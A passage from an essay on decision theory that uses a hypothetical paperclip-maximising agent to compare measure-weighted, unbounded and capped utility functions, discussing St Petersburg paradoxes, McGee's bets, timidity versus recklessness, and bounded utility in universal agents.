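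In UDASSA, observers also use the weights to work out which moment they should expect to be experiencing. *Summary of UDASSA* concedes that the rule, taken literally, seems to suggest that you might be a table, and Finney restricts it in practice to objects with a nature and complexity similar to ours. This use doesn't carry over to paperclips, because no observer needs to know how likely it is to be one. That leaves two possible reasons for an agent that wants paperclips to weight them: paperclips that are hard to locate might exist to a lesser degree, or the agent might care less about them.

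A bet that Dai (2001) posed to his mailing list in *relevance of the real measure* shows the difference. Only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment comes out differently in each. Before the experiment, you can bet 10 dollars at even odds on the outcome that occurs in A. Dai writes that the standard answer is to accept because A has the greater measure.

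The same bet can be made with paperclips instead of dollars, so that it adds 10 paperclips in universe A and removes 10 in universe B. If only one universe is real, and it is A with probability 0.9, a paperclip counter should accept because it expects to gain 8 paperclips. If both universes are real, the bet leaves the total number of paperclips unchanged, so a counter has no reason to accept. An agent with the measure objective still accepts, because the 10 paperclips it gains have nine times the weight of the 10 it loses. A counter could share that preference only if it thought paperclips in B were less real.

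The two objectives are different utility functions, and no change of units turns one into the other, because they imply different preferences between gambles. An agent that counts paperclips is indifferent between one paperclip for certain and an even chance of two, no matter which worlds they are in. An agent with the measure objective is also indifferent if both options concern the same world. But if the certain paperclip is in the world with $2^{40}$ cells and the gamble's paperclips are in the world with $2^{80}$, it is indifferent only if the gamble offers an even chance of $2^{41}$ paperclips, about two trillion.

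Weighting paperclips by measure instead of counting them therefore replaces the goal. Kosoy's discussion with Dai also supports this. She suggested that only the product of utility and measure may be meaningful, so that changing the measure amounts to changing the utility function. On that view, an agent that switches from counting paperclips to weighting them has adopted new values. The bound of one applies to those new values and doesn't settle what an agent that counts paperclips should do. A designer who only wanted a machine that makes paperclips in a universe of known size might not mind the change, but a machine whose goal was the largest number of paperclips would.

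Population ethics has a similar dispute. The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. Dai compared his own weighting of people to the average view, with each person's measure replacing one divided by the population. Averaging over paperclips would be useless because each is worth 1, so the average would be 1 as soon as one paperclip existed, and the agent could stop working. With equal addresses, the measure objective averages over places instead. It behaves like the total view among worlds of the same size and like an average across worlds of different sizes.

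Derek Parfit objected to the average view that whether we should have children would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The measure objective has a similar oddity, because it makes a world's value depend on how much empty space the world contains. If we add $2^{40}$ empty cells to the small world, whose $2^{40}$ cells are all full, every address needs one more bit and the world's value falls by half, though all the paperclips are still there. An agent that could stop its universe from growing would have a reason to do so. Neither the total view nor the average view makes value depend on empty space.

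A defender of the total view can also deny that infinite worlds require weights. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, the philosophers Tarsney and Wilkinson address the worry that in an infinite universe, views like total utilitarianism imply that none of our options is better than any other. They see reasonable prospects for extending such views to infinite worlds. On many of the extensions, an agent that can affect only a finite, bounded part of the universe may ignore the rest. A paperclip counter could likewise count only the paperclips within its reach, which would let it choose in any one infinite world without giving some paperclips more weight than others. This would not help with the universal prior, where the problem comes from infinitely many hypotheses about how many paperclips are within reach.

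## Can an agent keep the unbounded count, or should it cap it?

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can deal with a diverging expectation in two ways without giving some paperclips more weight than others. It can keep utility equal to the count and replace expected utility with another rule for comparing gambles, or it can keep expected utility and let utility level off below a ceiling as the count grows. Keeping the count is hard because an unbounded count conflicts with plausible principles about gambles, even if nobody computes an expectation.

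### A gamble that is better than itself

Paul Christiano published several short proofs of this conflict in 2022. The simplest makes three assumptions about which gambles are worse than which:

1. Antisymmetry: if A is worse than B, then B is not worse than A.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. That is, each outcome is worse than an even chance of the next one with the baseline otherwise. The baseline itself is worse than an even chance of the first outcome.
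3. Dominance: take two lists of gambles in which every gamble on the first list is worse than its counterpart on the second. Drawing a gamble at random from the first list is then worse than drawing from the second with the same probabilities.

For a paperclip counter, the baseline can be no paperclips and the sequence can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Now consider a lottery over these prizes, and replace each prize with a coin flip that the agent prefers to it:

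| Prize | Probability | Preferred coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

By Dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, pays 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, and pays nothing half the time. These are the old lottery's probabilities, so the lottery is better than itself, which Antisymmetry forbids. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, that it can compare every pair of gambles, or that its preferences are transitive.

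An agent could treat all such lotteries as tied and reject Dominance. It could still accept a weaker version, on which improving some gambles never makes the mixture worse. But Christiano's follow-up shows that, with unbounded utilities and transitivity, even the weaker version conflicts with the principle that a mixture of a worse and a better gamble lies strictly between them in value. An agent that treats all infinite lotteries as tied violates that principle, since it values a 50% chance of a St Petersburg ticket as much as the ticket itself.

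An agent whose utility has no lower or upper limit faces a further problem. Suppose a gamble pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the prizes from the start, every pair has a negative expectation. If we set the first prize aside and pair the rest, every group has a positive expectation. The same gamble is therefore a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing and also a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. The paperclip counter avoids this case because its count can't fall below zero.

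### McGee's bets

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines the philosopher Vann McGee's argument for bounded utility. The argument uses an endless series of simple bets. In a version for an agent that counts paperclips, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. On bet 1, the agent loses 1 paperclip if the first heads comes on flip 1 and wins 6 if it comes on flip 2. On bet 2, it loses 7 if the first heads comes on flip 2 and wins 22 if it comes on flip 3. In general, on bet $n$, it loses $n2^n - 1$ if the first heads comes on flip $n$ and wins $(n+1)2^{n+1} - 2$ if it comes on flip $n+1$.

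Each bet has an expected gain of exactly 1 paperclip. For bet 2, for example, 22/8 − 7/4 = 1. But if the agent accepts every bet and the first heads comes on flip 3, it wins 22 on bet 2 and loses 23 on bet 3. The agent loses one paperclip overall whichever flip gives the first heads. It needs only one paperclip to take part, because the winnings from the previous bet cover the rest of each loss.

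The obvious reply is that nobody can accept infinitely many bets, and the agent has an expected gain after any finite number. After ten bets, it loses one paperclip with probability 1,023/1,024 and wins 22,526 with probability 1/2,048, for an expected gain of 10 paperclips. McGee thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices to make.

A better reply is that the series of bets has no best stopping point. Taking one more bet always raises the expectation, yet taking them all guarantees a loss. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, accept that choosing a dominated strategy isn't especially blameworthy when every available strategy is dominated by another, as they say is the case in McGee's puzzle. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compared the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ⋯, which seems to add up to plus or minus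 infinity depending on how the terms are grouped. That doesn't imply that there is a largest integer, and by analogy the bets don't imply that an agent must cap its count.

### Two tickets and a taxi

Russell and Isaacs's own argument needs only two choices. Lin values money linearly and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, which depends on a different coin, and to add \$100. The trip to make the swap costs \$50, so Lin goes. Before they swap, she learns that ticket B has paid out just \$16. Ticket A is still unresolved and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home \$50 poorer.

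The same thing would have happened whatever ticket B had paid. Lin could have stayed at home with ticket A and her \$50, which would have been better in every case. Planning ahead doesn't help if the stranger instead comes to Lin to tell her what ticket A has paid. She foresees that once she knows, she will pay \$100 to swap it for ticket B, so she pays \$50 to avoid the meeting.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has a finite or countably infinite list of possible answers. Under the principle, one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good given every answer and better given at least one. Lin prefers ticket B given any result for ticket A, and she prefers A given any result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

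When a question has finitely many answers, this is the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is central to expected utility theory. One of the best reasons to accept it is that people who violate it choose dominated strategies and pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that this reason applies equally to questions with infinitely many answers. Dismissing Lin's losses as harmless therefore also weakens the case for maximising expected utility in ordinary choices.

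The infinite principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. It therefore rules out the count objective, since 2 paperclips, 4 paperclips, 8 paperclips and so on form such a sequence. But it doesn't rule out infinite value. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that preferences of the permitted kind can be represented by sequences of bounded numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at later ones only to break ties. For example, someone might care about any chance of visiting an aquarium more than any chance of visiting a park. Allowing infinite value doesn't help a paperclip counter, because no finite number of paperclips is infinitely better than another.

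Russell and Isaacs argue for giving up unbounded preferences, but they end by saying they aren't sure what to think. They discuss an imaginary Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem reasonable to them, but the principle rules out such preferences unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

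### Other rules for an agent that keeps counting

The proofs all use gambles with infinitely many possible results, so the agent could refuse to rank some of these. An unbounded count is consistent if the agent ranks only finite lotteries, as *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* also points out, but a weaker restriction can also work. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) extended the classical theorems to unbounded utility, covering normal distributions and any other distribution with a finite mean. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to also permit unbounded utilities.

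These results show that an unbounded count is coherent over a suitable set of gambles. But the agent's options must belong to that set, and under the universal prior they don't, so the agent would also need a prior with thinner tails. Requiring each choice to have finitely many possible results doesn't work well either. If an engineer builds a paperclip counter without knowing which of infinitely many finite gambles it will face, the engineer's choice already has infinitely many possible results.

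An agent could also rank all gambles but let the ranking depend on more than the probabilities of the prizes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that coherence requires this for gambles like St Petersburg. Suppose $Z$ is a St Petersburg ticket and one extra coin is flipped. Ticket $X$ pays 2 paperclips on heads and twice the value of $Z$ on tails, while ticket $Y$ does the reverse. $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. But $X$ and $Y$ together always pay 2 more than two copies of $Z$. If the agent is indifferent between $X$ and $Z$ and between $Y$ and $Z$, it should be indifferent to swapping two copies of $Z$ for $X$ and $Y$, even though the swap is certain to earn it 2 paperclips.

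A more cautious agent could follow only stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes as a general principle of choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Stochastic dominance ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg. *Exceeding Expectations* argues that dominance settles more choices once agents account for their uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of what they choose.

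This helps a paperclip counter only so much, because the count can't go below zero. Suppose there might be no other paperclips, and the agent can either make one for certain or take an independent gamble that might yield none. The sure paperclip guarantees a total of at least one, while the gamble might leave a total of zero, so the gamble can never dominate, even if it offers a 99.9% chance of a trillion.

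The agent could also ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a careful version, which they call tail discounting, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The agent sets aside the best and worst results of each gamble, up to some small probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. If that probability is one in a million, a St Petersburg ticket is worth about 20 paperclips. But the agent then prefers a chance of one paperclip just above the threshold to a chance of $10^{80}$ paperclips just below it. It would also still give up any guaranteed number of paperclips for a 1.1-in-a-million chance of a large enough number.

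### Counting people

The conflict also arises for an agent that counts happy people, where it involves fairness to individuals. Goodsell (2021), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for risky welfare aggregation*, shows that Anteriority is inconsistent with other central principles about value. Anteriority is the principle that two prospects are equally good if they are identical from the perspective of every possible person's welfare.

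The conflict can arise in this example. Suppose possible people are sorted into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and anyone who exists will be equally happy. In the first prospect, exactly one group exists, and it is group $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. In the second, the same lottery picks $n$, but a coin flip then decides which half of group $n+1$ exists. One member of the first group also exists, chosen by another coin flip.

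Every possible person has the same chance of existing in both prospects. Someone in group 3, for instance, has a chance of 1/8 in the first, and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in the second. Anteriority therefore implies that the prospects are equally good. But when the lottery picks $n$, the first prospect contains $2^n$ people and the second contains $2^n + 1$. If an extra happy person makes the world better, the second prospect turns out better in every case. Someone who adds up people must deny either that the second prospect is better or Anteriority, and Goodsell presents his result as a challenge to Anteriority.

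### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that the choice between keeping and capping the count doesn't depend on accepting expected utility theory. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of surviving the night.

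Any theory must refuse some trade of this kind no matter how large the prize (timidity), prefer a minuscule chance of a vast prize to any sure thing (recklessness), or deny that "better than" is transitive. A paperclip counter is reckless. It accepts every trade because each one multiplies its expected number of paperclips by 9.99.

Recklessness has problems beyond the bad bargain. A reckless agent must either value some gamble, like a St Petersburg ticket, above every one of its possible results, or sometimes prefer an option that turns out no better in any case. It also prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize that is certain. It might spend nearly all its resources searching for a way to make infinitely many paperclips, however unlikely the search was to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas find all three positions unpalatable and don't endorse any of them.

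### Capping the count

The simplest ceiling comes from a utility function such as

$$U(N) = \frac{N}{N + c},$$

where $N$ is the number of paperclips and $c$ is a positive constant. Utility reaches one half at $N = c$ and approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but never gets there. Its expectation therefore always exists. McGee's bets lose their force too, because with bounded utility, a series of improvements can't end in a sure loss.

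With a cap, the agent still always prefers more paperclips, so it ranks guaranteed numbers of them exactly as a counter does. The measure objective lacks this advantage, since it can prefer a trillion paperclips in a small world to a thousand times as many in a large one. A cap changes only the agent's attitude to gambles. It is compatible with the original goal if that goal was just "more is better", with no claim that twice as many paperclips are twice as good.

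With $c = 10^{12}$, utility levels off as follows:

| Paperclips already made | Utility | Gain from another trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 trillion | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 trillion | 2/3 | 1/12 |
| 9 trillion | 9/10 | 1/110 |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.999 | about $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | $1 - 10^{-12}$ | about $10^{-24}$ |

The first trillion paperclips are worth three times as much as the second trillion. At $10^{24}$ paperclips, the agent is almost indifferent to further growth, because reaching $10^{80}$ would add about $10^{-12}$ to its utility, about as much as the first paperclip did.

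If the devil's prizes are paperclips, starting with one, this agent accepts 15 trades. It then has a 98.5% chance of $10^{15}$ paperclips, and it would refuse to add another tenth of a percent of risk for any finite number. A mugger can't gain much by naming larger numbers either. If he asks for one paperclip and promises a practically unlimited number, the agent hands it over only if it thinks he has more than about a $1/(N + c)$ chance of delivering. With no other paperclips around, that threshold is one in a trillion.

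### Where does c come from?

The mugger's success therefore depends on $c$, and nothing about paperclips determines the value of $c$. Changing $c$ changes the agent's preferences, not just the units of utility. Suppose the agent can have a trillion paperclips for certain or an even chance of a hundred trillion. With $c = 10^{12}$, the sure trillion has an expected utility of 0.500 and the gamble 0.495. With $c = 10^{15}$, the gamble has about 45 times the expected utility of the sure trillion.

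A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a bound looks like insensitivity to scale if it takes effect at quantities we might really encounter, and that if it takes effect only far beyond them, the agent behaves in practice as if it had no bound. The author replied that his own bound was very high, above his hopes for a good future but not wildly so, and that he wanted it for consistency in extreme cases, not for practical decisions. That answer is reasonable for a person with ordinary options, but an agent that takes the universal prior literally considers astronomically large numbers in every decision, so $c$ always affects what it does.

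The agent also can't adopt the cap only partly, because giving even 1% of the weight to the uncapped version leaves utility unbounded, as with a ceiling on intensity. Beckstead and Thomas derive the same result for people who are unsure which theory of value is right. If such people treat this uncertainty like any other in expected utility theory, and prefer whatever all the theories agree is better, then any confidence in a reckless theory makes their preferences reckless.

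### Paperclips in distant galaxies

If total utility is capped, the value of making paperclips here depends on how many exist elsewhere. Critics call this the Egyptology objection, after Parfit's complaint that average utilitarianism makes our choices depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

Suppose the agent must choose between a sure trillion paperclips and an even chance of 2.5 trillion, with $c = 10^{12}$. If there are no other paperclips, the sure trillion has the higher expected utility, 0.50 against 0.36. If ten trillion already exist in another galaxy, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.9175 against 0.9167. The agent would therefore have to estimate how many paperclips exist in distant galaxies before choosing, even though its choice doesn't affect them.

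Uncertainty about those galaxies makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent is almost certain that $10^{24}$ paperclips exist elsewhere, but gives a one-in-a-million chance that there are none. One act makes a trillion paperclips if the others exist, and a second makes a single paperclip if they don't. The first has an expected utility of about $10^{-24}$ and the second about $10^{-18}$, so the agent prefers the second by a factor of a million. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia with the same problem. Its historians can't quite rule out a terrible past that earlier generations covered up, and a bounded theory may favour a small benefit that arrives only if that past happened.

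A differently shaped cap removes part of the problem. With

$$U(N) = 1 - e^{-N/c},$$

a known number $M$ of distant paperclips multiplies what is at stake in every option by the same factor, $e^{-M/c}$, and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The same holds if $M$ is uncertain but unrelated to the results of the agent's options. The sure trillion then beats the gamble however many paperclips the lost civilisation made. But the agent's options may pay off in exactly the cases where many or few distant paperclips exist, as with the $10^{24}$. The exponential version then does far worse, because $e^{-M/c}$ becomes absurdly small.

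Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has a problem of this kind, as long as distant goods count in full. In their example, one option creates a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability. A timid theory can still fail to rank it higher, because it would create those lives only if another galaxy already contained many.

An agent that caps only the difference it makes can choose the worse act. Suppose a coin flip determines whether 10 trillion paperclips exist elsewhere (heads) or none (tails). Act A adds 5 trillion either way. Act B adds nothing on heads and 16 trillion on tails. The universe ends up with an even chance of 15 trillion or 5 trillion under A, and of 10 trillion or 16 trillion under B, so B is clearly better for anyone who wants paperclips to exist. But an agent that applies $N/(N+c)$ to its own contribution chooses A, with an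 expected utility of 0.83 against 0.47 for B.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offered a milder reply, suggesting that the objection matters less if we add value gradually and can see the returns diminish. This helps an agent that can observe most of the relevant paperclips, but not one that is mainly uncertain about places it will never see.

### When everyone prefers the gamble

A cap on the total welfare of a population has another drawback. Suppose a trillion people can each have one unit of welfare for certain, or a single coin flip can give everyone 2.5 units on heads and nothing on tails. If each person maximises expected welfare, everyone prefers the flip, because it gives them 1.25 expected units instead of 1. A social planner who applies $N/(N+c)$ to total welfare, with $c = 10^{12}$, refuses the flip, because the expected values are again 0.50 for the certain option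 and 0.36 for the flip. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

The principle strongly favours adding up. Pietro Cibinel explains that ex ante Pareto and a simple dominance principle together imply, under weak assumptions, that society must rank policies by a sum of the quantities whose expectations individuals maximise. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends this kind of result to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility theory.

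A planner could cap each person's utility instead of the total. In a fixed population, this satisfies ex ante Pareto if people's preferences level off in the same way. But the sum still has no ceiling if the number of people can grow without limit. The Pareto objection doesn't apply to paperclips, because they have no prospects or preferences.

The adding-up view has this kind of conflict too. In the example with groups of possible people, it ranks one prospect above another although every possible person has the same chances in both. But this conflict requires a gamble with infinitely many results, whereas the cap goes against everyone's preferences about a single coin flip. The cap's drawbacks therefore look larger for an agent whose gambles all have finite expectations. For an agent with the universal prior, the count gives no ranking at all, while the cap at least gives rankings, even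 if they are odd.

### Bounded utility in universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter's recent paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* bounds the utility of universal agents without stating a bound as a separate assumption. It requires utility to be continuous, which makes it bounded if actions and perceptions come from finite sets.

The converse fails, as the capped count shows. Suppose the agent's utility is $N/(N+c)$, where $N$ is the number of paperclips it ever perceives. However long it has gone without seeing one, its final utility could still be anything from 0 to almost 1, so no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine that utility even roughly. The agent can then lack a best policy even though all its expected utilities exist. For example, if it can convert its metal into paperclips only once and its stock of metal doubles with every step it waits, converting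 one step later is always better, as starting the blissful experience one step later was in the earlier case.

Discounting later perceptions would restore continuity. If each perception can add only a limited number of new paperclips and each step counts for half as much as the one before, the discounted count is both continuous and bounded, even without $N/(N+c)$. But the agent then prefers one paperclip now to a thousand ten steps later, whereas a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips would choose the thousand.
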